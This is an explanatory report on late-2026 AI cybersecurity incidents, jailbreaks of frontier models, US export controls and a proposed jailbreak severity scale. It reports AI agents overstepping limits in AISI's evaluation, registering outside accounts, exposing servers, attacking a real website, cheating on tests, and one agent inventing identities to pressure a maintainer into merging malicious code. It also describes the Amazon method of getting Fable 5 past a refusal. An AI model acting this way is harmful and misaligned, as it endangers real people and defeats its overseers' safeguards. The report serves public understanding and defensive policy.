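OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI restated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed Sol as High rather than Critical. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, which implies that it had not rated the internal research model Critical.

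OpenAI nevertheless took some of the steps that a Critical rating would have required. It stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework.

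Johnston separately complained about the rules for High models, which require protection against misbehaviour when OpenAI uses a model heavily in-house. In February, OpenAI had argued that this requirement applied only to models able to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The July agents worked for days, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not extended its production safeguards to all internal evaluations.

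### AISI's own incident

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The source was a hacking evaluation that had begun three days earlier. AISI stopped it within an hour of the alert and published its findings in early August.

In AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute explains that it had run the evaluation 122 times, using seven models and two cyber ranges. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations:

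| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI had disabled Sol's cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. None of the agents broke out of the test environment.

OpenAI (2026) describes Sol's two actions. In the first, Sol looked for a way into the simulated network using an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and it registered accounts with outside services. In the second, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held code for exploiting a known flaw in the simulated network, but the set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

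Mythos 5 went much further. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

Sol's lower count is weak evidence that it is safer than Mythos 5. Most of the actions came from one agent's long campaign, and agents in later runs reused what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that in AISI's separate study of cheating, Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, compared with 7.8% for Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

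The test design also contributed to the agents' misbehavior. AISI's instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack but did not explain what they could do on the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It planned an independent review with METR.

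In a third case, which emerged at the same time, Irregular told OpenAI that an error in its test environment had given OpenAI models access to the internet. The fictional target of one exercise shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website. OpenAI did not name the model. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, Anthropic had disclosed a very similar case the week before.

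### Misuse of the public model

Nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of someone using a jailbreak of the public Sol in a real attack between its release in July and early December 2026. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

Victims can rarely identify the model behind an attack. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but still could not identify the model, and both of its suggestions were wrong. It learned the answer only because OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored. A criminal who attacked a company with a jailbroken Sol would not tell the company which model was used.

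OpenAI can notice misuse more easily because it can see accounts and conversations. But a good jailbreak may keep the monitor from flagging the conversation, and OpenAI decides which cases to make public. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, predates Sol, but it describes attackers who combine AI with ordinary tools and sometimes use several models. That would make Sol's part in an attack harder to isolate.

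The lack of public cases is stronger evidence that few occurred if such cases often become public. If each had a 5% chance of becoming public, ten cases would all stay hidden about 60% of the time, but a hundred would all stay hidden less than 1% of the time. If the chance were only 1%, a hundred cases would all stay hidden 37% of the time. Nobody knows the true rate. It is probably higher for large, destructive attacks, which attract investigators, than for quiet theft, so the lack of public cases is better evidence against the disasters OpenAI had in mind than against ordinary crime.

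Even if nobody has misused Sol in this way, its safeguards may not be the reason, since attackers could have used open-weight models instead.

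## The Fable 5 jailbreak and the export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got the model to find software flaws after it refused a direct request to look for them. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone that night and restored it on 1 July. Most public information about the Amazon research comes from Anthropic and one outside specialist that Anthropic showed it to.

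### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities.

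Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Fable 5 may therefore refuse to help a programmer find a simple flaw that older models would find. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should still produce only harmless answers. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on its claim that Amazon's method got into the margin and no further.

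### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the research. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, in several manual steps.

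According to Anthropic, Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case. When the company tried the same problems on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the method could have done. If many models can find a flaw, finding it doesn't show whether the jailbroken Fable 5 could also have found flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic could test this by using the method on much harder code. The company says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

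The exploit is also harder to dismiss than the list of flaws. In its later guide to Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic allows much of the work of finding simple flaws but lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that the classifiers should block. The exploit is of little use to an attacker because Haiku 4.5 can also write it, but the safeguards still let through a kind of help that they were meant to stop.

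Moussouris denies that the researchers bypassed the guardrails, because defenders need this kind of help. But in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she said that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". The two statements are compatible if she means that the researchers tried to bypass the guardrails but got only help that the model should give anyway. Anthropic considers the method a minor jailbreak, because it produced something that the safeguards block out of caution.

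### From Amazon to the White House

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding promptly. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call that White House officials had scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did the same day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account to people familiar with Amazon, who also said Jassy had told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

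Other reports suggest Amazon's warning was less accidental. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

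The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. According to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the agency replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. Moussouris's description of the Amazon research supports only a much narrower claim. The NSA may have had its own evidence, but the press accounts don't describe any.

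Jeffrey Kessler heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. He told a congressional hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

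Officials may also have been worried about China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. This would help explain why the government used export controls. But Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it gained access, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak.

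The government already distrusted Anthropic. In the spring, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos. Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when the government asked. Press reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the Amazon finding may have influenced the timing of the order more than the decision to issue it.

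### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm Washington time. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter said Anthropic needed a licence to send Mythos 5 or Fable 5 abroad or to transfer either model to a "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Nolan notes that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

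Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the order's legal form. The bureau can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. Under a rule on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The order covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so it applied to a French tourist using Fable 5 in Boston as well as to a user in Paris.

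Blocking foreign internet connections would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and no time to build one because the order took effect immediately. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 pm, the company had switched both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

The order restricted foreign nationals on paper, but the government appears to have wanted to take the models away from Americans too. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Lutnick that night and said the models would have to come down, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

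The order's legal basis was uncertain. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence work by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Fable 5's users also never receive the model. They only exchange text with it, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The Harvard essay suggests that the department might answer that a foreign company could collect enough replies to train a copy. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule does not cover the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

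A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Kessler told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and that letters of this kind do not need such a review.

### The request to fix or withdraw the model

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the most detailed public version of the government's case in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had issued the order "reluctantly". Sacks presented this secondhand account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government.

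Officials who took part gave Politico a slightly different version. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official called the controls a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us".

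A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 pm and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Later that day, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. However, the company had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order.

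Both sides agree that the government wanted the models down and that Anthropic left them up until the order arrived. The letter came more than four hours after the 1 pm call, which was long enough for both a 90-minute deadline and hours of pleading. The claim that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak is more doubtful. He argued that it was minor and asked for more time, which officials who wanted immediate action could easily have taken as a refusal. Ninety minutes was also very little time for a repair, since the one the government eventually accepted took more than two weeks.

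Anthropic made four main arguments in its statement:

- The jailbreak was narrow. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.
- The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known.
- Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.
- No tester had found a universal jailbreak, despite thousands of hours of attempts by Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private organisations.

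The last claim depends on Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak, because AISI's partial success against Fable 5 might count as one under OpenAI's definition.

Anthropic also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This is a strong objection to a general rule of recalling models over such jailbreaks, since probably every model has them. But the government did not say it was applying a general rule, and an official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

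The two sides also disagree about whether the government had approved the release. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that officials knew of the plan and did not object. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that the Commerce Department and CAISI tested Fable 5 beforehand and did not tell Anthropic to hold it back. In either case, the government could have raised concerns about the safeguards before the release.

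### The specialists' objections

On 14 June, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they asked the government to lift the order. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number of signatories at nearly 150. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

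Moussouris, who signed the letter, argued that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at repairing code. The researchers had asked for help with finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix, which is also what defenders do. Attackers could still turn to foreign and open-weight models, which she expected to match Fable and Mythos within months.

She also cited an earlier mistake. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement between countries, added rules on "intrusion software" that were so broad they accidentally covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

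Anthropic had asked for Moussouris's opinion, which is a reason for some caution, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the department she was criticising.

The number of signatories is weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the research and were willing to sign regardless of what it contained. Their opinion is better evidence of the harm to defenders, since many of them do defensive work. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, although some kept an older version, Mythos Preview.

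Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. Jenkins meant that criminals didn't need Fable 5. An official could reply that the demonstration shows how weak existing safeguards are, and that the weakness matters more as models become more capable.

Sacks responded to the claim that the jailbreak was minor by saying that a way around a cyberweapon's safeguards is serious almost by definition. This makes sense if the method could unlock the full abilities of Mythos 5. The simple flaws in Amazon's report would then be only a sample of what it could do. If the method worked only for simple repairs, Anthropic and the specialists were right that the order achieved little. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government had run its own tests,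 but gave no results that would settle the question.

### How the controls were lifted

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by 14 June. They met Commerce Department officials, Cairncross and the head of CAISI on 15 June, but by 16 June the talks had ended without a deal. Negotiations soon resumed. According to the US official, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and asked for more.

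Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it without a licence to a list of approved organisations. The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos, but major questions remain*, 2026). Restoring Mythos 5 first was reasonable because the government could choose who received it, whereas Fable 5 would be available to anyone. In his letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and future releases (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

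On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had joined the negotiations. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic kept working with the government on which other partners would get Mythos 5.

The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The 99% figure covers one known method, so it is weak evidence about jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet.

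The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Moussouris had said that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is accurate, she was wrong about the first point, but she was right that a fix would have drawbacks. Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks.

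Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI rejected Anthropic's early changes, though safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one method. If CAISI thought highly of the original safeguards, the technical case for shutting the model down looks weaker.

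Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond the jailbreak. It agreed to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with them, and provide computing power for government research. It promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and work on a shared way of rating them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Lutnick's letter also recorded a commitment to notify the government of malicious activity. The published accounts do not show whether the new classifier would have been enough without these promises.

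## How the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks compare with Fable's

The day after GPT-5.6 Sol's public release, Forlini and Kahn judged AISI's jailbreaks "potentially more severe" than the one Amazon had found in Fable 5. Going by the published descriptions, they were probably right, but most of those descriptions come from the companies that make the models. Neither Amazon nor AISI has published its attack, so outsiders cannot compare their severity directly.

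Forlini and Kahn gave two reasons. First, AISI called its jailbreaks universal, while Anthropic called Amazon's narrow. Second, AISI's jailbreaks got Sol to exploit flaws, while Amazon's, as the reporters understood it, only got Fable 5 to find them.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Amazon | AISI |
| Breadth | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Universal, by OpenAI's definition |
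| Capability unlocked | Finding several flaws; one exploit | Long tasks, including finding flaws and developing exploits |
| Finders' access | No inside information reported | Extensive grey-box |
| Time needed | Not published | Often within hours |
| Model public at the time | Yes | No, though selected partners had a preview from 26 June |
| Repair before public release | No; Anthropic added a classifier before the relaunch | OpenAI worked on fixes but published no result |
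| Underlying model | Mythos 5, which Anthropic ranked above every other model at hacking | Sol, which Fortune called close to Mythos |
| Published accounts | Anthropic and Katie Moussouris | OpenAI's system card and a post by Xander Davies |

The times are weak evidence of which model was easier to break. Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding to officials two days after Fable 5's release, so Amazon needed at most two days unless it had earlier access. The work could have taken an hour, or it could have occupied a large team for the full two days.

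### Universal and narrow

OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate when it reported "universal" jailbreaks of its own model. Anthropic had good reason to play down Amazon's finding, because the government had just used it to justify export controls. CNAS and the Center for AI Safety both attributed the word "narrow" to Anthropic without adopting it themselves. Two weeks after the export control order, CNAS wrote that the exact severity of the problem "remains contested".

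*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an article co-written by Adam Gleave, says that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release.

Outside opinion on Amazon's finding is divided. Moussouris broadly agreed with Anthropic, while the National Security Agency reportedly took a much graver view.

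Anthropic also changed its own description of the jailbreak. It called the jailbreak narrow on 12 June, but its post of 30 June classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor. The post defines minor jailbreaks as those that mostly unlock requests the safeguards block out of caution. Its other two groups are narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The exploit in Amazon's report makes the minor classification debatable.

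A "narrow" jailbreak can still work on many targets. Amazon's method unlocked one kind of help, but an attacker might have been able to use it on any program whose source code was available. If an attacker had used it to find serious flaws in 1,000 programs, it would have been far more dangerous than a universal jailbreak that produced 1,000 textbook answers.

How widely a jailbreak appears to work also depends on how hard its finders tried to extend it. AISI tested whether its jailbreaks worked on long tasks. The published accounts don't show that Amazon's researchers tried to extend their method to other kinds of hacking. They may have reported it as soon as it worked, which would have been responsible. CNAS also mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. If those researchers used other methods, the narrowness of Amazon's jailbreak is little evidence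 of how weak the safeguards were overall.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Fortune's second reason was out of date when the article appeared. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Both sets of jailbreaks therefore got the models to do some exploit development.

The models still did very different amounts of work. Fable 5 produced one demonstration, and Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into tests. Some of AISI's jailbreaks let Sol complete long tasks on its own. An attacker could leave a model jailbroken this way running against many targets, so even moderately difficult exploits would be a more serious problem.

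AISI and OpenAI have not published how difficult Sol's exploits were. Anthropic reproduced Fable 5's exploit with all eight of the other models it tried, which is the main evidence that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. No one has published a similar check for Sol. If GPT-5.5 or an open-weight model could have completed the same tasks, Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 would apply to Sol too.

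This makes it easy to compare the two unfairly, by judging Fable 5's jailbreak on the flaws Amazon reported and Sol's on everything Sol can do. Fable 5's then looks minor and Sol's look serious. Judging both by what the underlying model can do would favour Sol, because Fable 5's underlying model, Mythos 5, was probably better at hacking. A jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities would be at least as serious as AISI's, but Anthropic denies that Amazon's method did so.

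### Access and exposure to the public

Nothing published suggests that Amazon's researchers had inside information like AISI's, and their request was simple enough for Anthropic to summarise in a sentence. An outsider would therefore probably have found Amazon's method more easily than AISI's.

The public also had access to Fable 5 when Amazon found the jailbreak. Anyone who discovered the same method could have used it from 9 June until Anthropic switched the model off on the night of 12 June. AISI reported its jailbreaks before Sol's public release, so OpenAI had a chance to fix them first. In the two weeks before the release, only government-approved preview partners could use Sol.

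Amazon's jailbreak may therefore have been the greater immediate danger, even if AISI's were more severe. But if OpenAI's repairs left one of AISI's jailbreaks working after 9 July, an attacker could have had months to find and use it, rather than three days.

### Tests of both models

FAR.AI attacked Fable 5 and Sol under the same conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. It published the results on 29 July in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI failed to reliably jailbreak either model, but it succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

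This result suggests that both models were among the better defended in July, but it does not show which was stronger. It came after OpenAI's fixes and Anthropic's new classifier, so it does not compare the safeguards that AISI and Amazon broke. It also does not contradict AISI's finding, because a system can withstand an attacker on a limited budget and still fail against experts who can see why it blocks them.

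AISI's own attack on Fable 5 offers a closer comparison. AISI got Sol to complete some long tasks but could not get Fable 5 to do so reliably. This fits Fortune's judgement that the Sol jailbreaks were more severe, and it does not depend on Amazon's report. However, AISI warned against using its Fable 5 results to compare the models.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Software companies rate flaws from 0 to 10 on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but jailbreaks had no equivalent in June. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. It argued that without an agreed scale, developers do not know which jailbreaks to fix first and governments do not know when to act.

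Forlini and Kahn described the scale as a joint project of Anthropic and the Trump administration. According to Anthropic's posts, the government had a smaller role, giving feedback on a draft that the companies were writing. Anthropic separately promised to work with officials on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Forlini and Kahn noted that OpenAI was not among the companies first named. This may simply be because Anthropic began with partners in its own programme. Anthropic also invited other developers to join.

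Soon after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft with five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity: Informational (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a High jailbreak would be 25 times as serious as a Low one.

Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions and add the scores to find its level:

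- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. If the score is 0, the review stops and the jailbreak is Informational.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the method works on. A method that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
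- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the method needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the method. A public method gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have given attackers something no other tool could, but finding it today would give them nothing because every scanner detects it. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs.

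A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall without anyone fixing it. Jailbreaks of Sol will score lower as open-weight models catch up with it.

Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbroken model had found a new critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer could not fix the jailbreak soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other known weaknesses. The draft does not specify who makes this decision. Anthropic and the government could have used the same scale in June and still disagreed.

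### Scoring the two cases

Anthropic's rules are detailed enough for a rough comparison, though not for an exact level in either case. These ratings are estimates from the published descriptions:

| Question | Amazon's jailbreak | AISI's jailbreaks | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 for the published results | Probably above 0 | What each could do on problems too hard for other available models |
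| Breadth | Above 0, probably low or medium | Probably high | How many kinds of task each worked on |
| Ease of weaponisation | Medium: a simple request, then manual steps | Probably high for those that completed long tasks | How often each failed or needed another try |
| Discoverability | 0 while secret; high once described publicly | 0 while secret | How long outsiders would take to find them |

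If reviewers judged Amazon's jailbreak by the results in Amazon's report, they would stop at the first question and rate it Informational, because other public models matched those results. AISI's jailbreaks would then almost certainly rank higher, since they seemed to preserve Sol's abilities, and Sol without safeguards had found previously unknown flaws in current products.

The ranking could change if Amazon's method also worked on problems that only Mythos 5 could solve. Its capability gain might then be as high as 4, and it would gain more points for being easy to find. AISI's jailbreaks would still get 0 for discoverability because AISI kept them secret. Amazon's could then match or overtake them, depending on the scores for breadth and weaponisation. The most useful new evidence for the comparison would be a test of Amazon's method on harder code for Fable 5, and the jailbroken model's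 output for Sol.

Under the secrecy rule, a jailbreak that took AISI three hours to find gets the same 0 for discoverability as one that took three months, provided the testers tell only the developer. This makes sense for the danger from that particular method, since attackers cannot use a method they do not have. But other people may well independently find a jailbreak that took experts only three hours.

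The scale's four questions don't cover how many people can use the model or whether the developer has already fixed the jailbreak, so a jailbreak found before release could get the same score as one found in a model with millions of users. The scale would therefore not reflect one of the clearest differences between the two cases.

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises a similar objection. CVSS rates a flaw without considering whether attackers are using it or can reach the affected system. The newsletter cites research finding that prioritizing fixes by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also notes that the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a method that considers more of the context. For a jailbreak, the context would include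 which systems the model can reach and what it can do there without human approval.

Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer an independent body, such as the security organisation OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author has an interest in the outcome as a founding member of that project. The concern is still reasonable, because Anthropic's rating of Amazon's jailbreak would depend heavily on Anthropic's own tests of other models.

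### Progress by December 2026

The work has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's four criteria.

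OpenAI's membership does not commit it to publishing scores. Its summary of AISI's attacks on Sol did not include a severity rating, and in late November Anthropic still called its scale an "early draft" on its page. A common scale could make future cases easier to compare, but scoring the jailbreaks of Fable 5 and Sol would still require evidence that Amazon, Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI have kept private.

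## The restricted release and what the finding changed

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July 2026, 13 days later than planned, because the US government had asked it to start with a small group of partners. Nothing published connects that request to AISI's jailbreaks. The jailbreaks led OpenAI to repair specific weaknesses and promise more testing. They had no visible effect on the release date, on OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient, or on how the government treated the model.

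### The government's request

On 22 June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its specialist model for security professionals. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the update drew little political pushback, although the model scored 85.6% on CyberGym. Four days later, OpenAI reported a score of 83.6% for Sol. The two tests may have differed in their set-up, but hacking ability alone probably doesn't explain why the government stepped in over Sol. Unlike GPT-5.5-Cyber, Sol was meant to be available to anyone.

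The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable order of 12 June, so the request was not simply a reaction to that case.

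Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on 24 June. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. Techopedia gives a stronger, secondhand account, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without approval. If that account is accurate, OpenAI had much less choice than the word "request" suggests.

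### The preview for approved partners

Altman told employees in a memo on 25 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, The Information reported. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The preview opened on 26 June. Partners could use the models through Codex and OpenAI's API, but not in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's public wording was milder than Altman's. It wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation. According to Wired's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, its executives told reporters that the company sent officials a list of customers and received feedback, but they could not explain how the White House made its decisions. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers needed government clearance before getting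 access. Altman's memo is the best evidence that officials could turn a customer down, although the published accounts don't mention any rejections.

OpenAI planned to add more partners the following week, including some outside the United States. By 8 July it was expanding the preview globally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. The company had agreed to the process because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" on X and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day.

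The delay gave OpenAI's testers more time. The four private firms were still attacking Sol's safeguards in early July. If OpenAI had launched on 26 June as planned, the public would have had the model during that work and during any AISI testing after that date. OpenAI disliked the request that led to the delay, but the delay may have kept some of the jailbreaks out of public reach until the company had worked on them.

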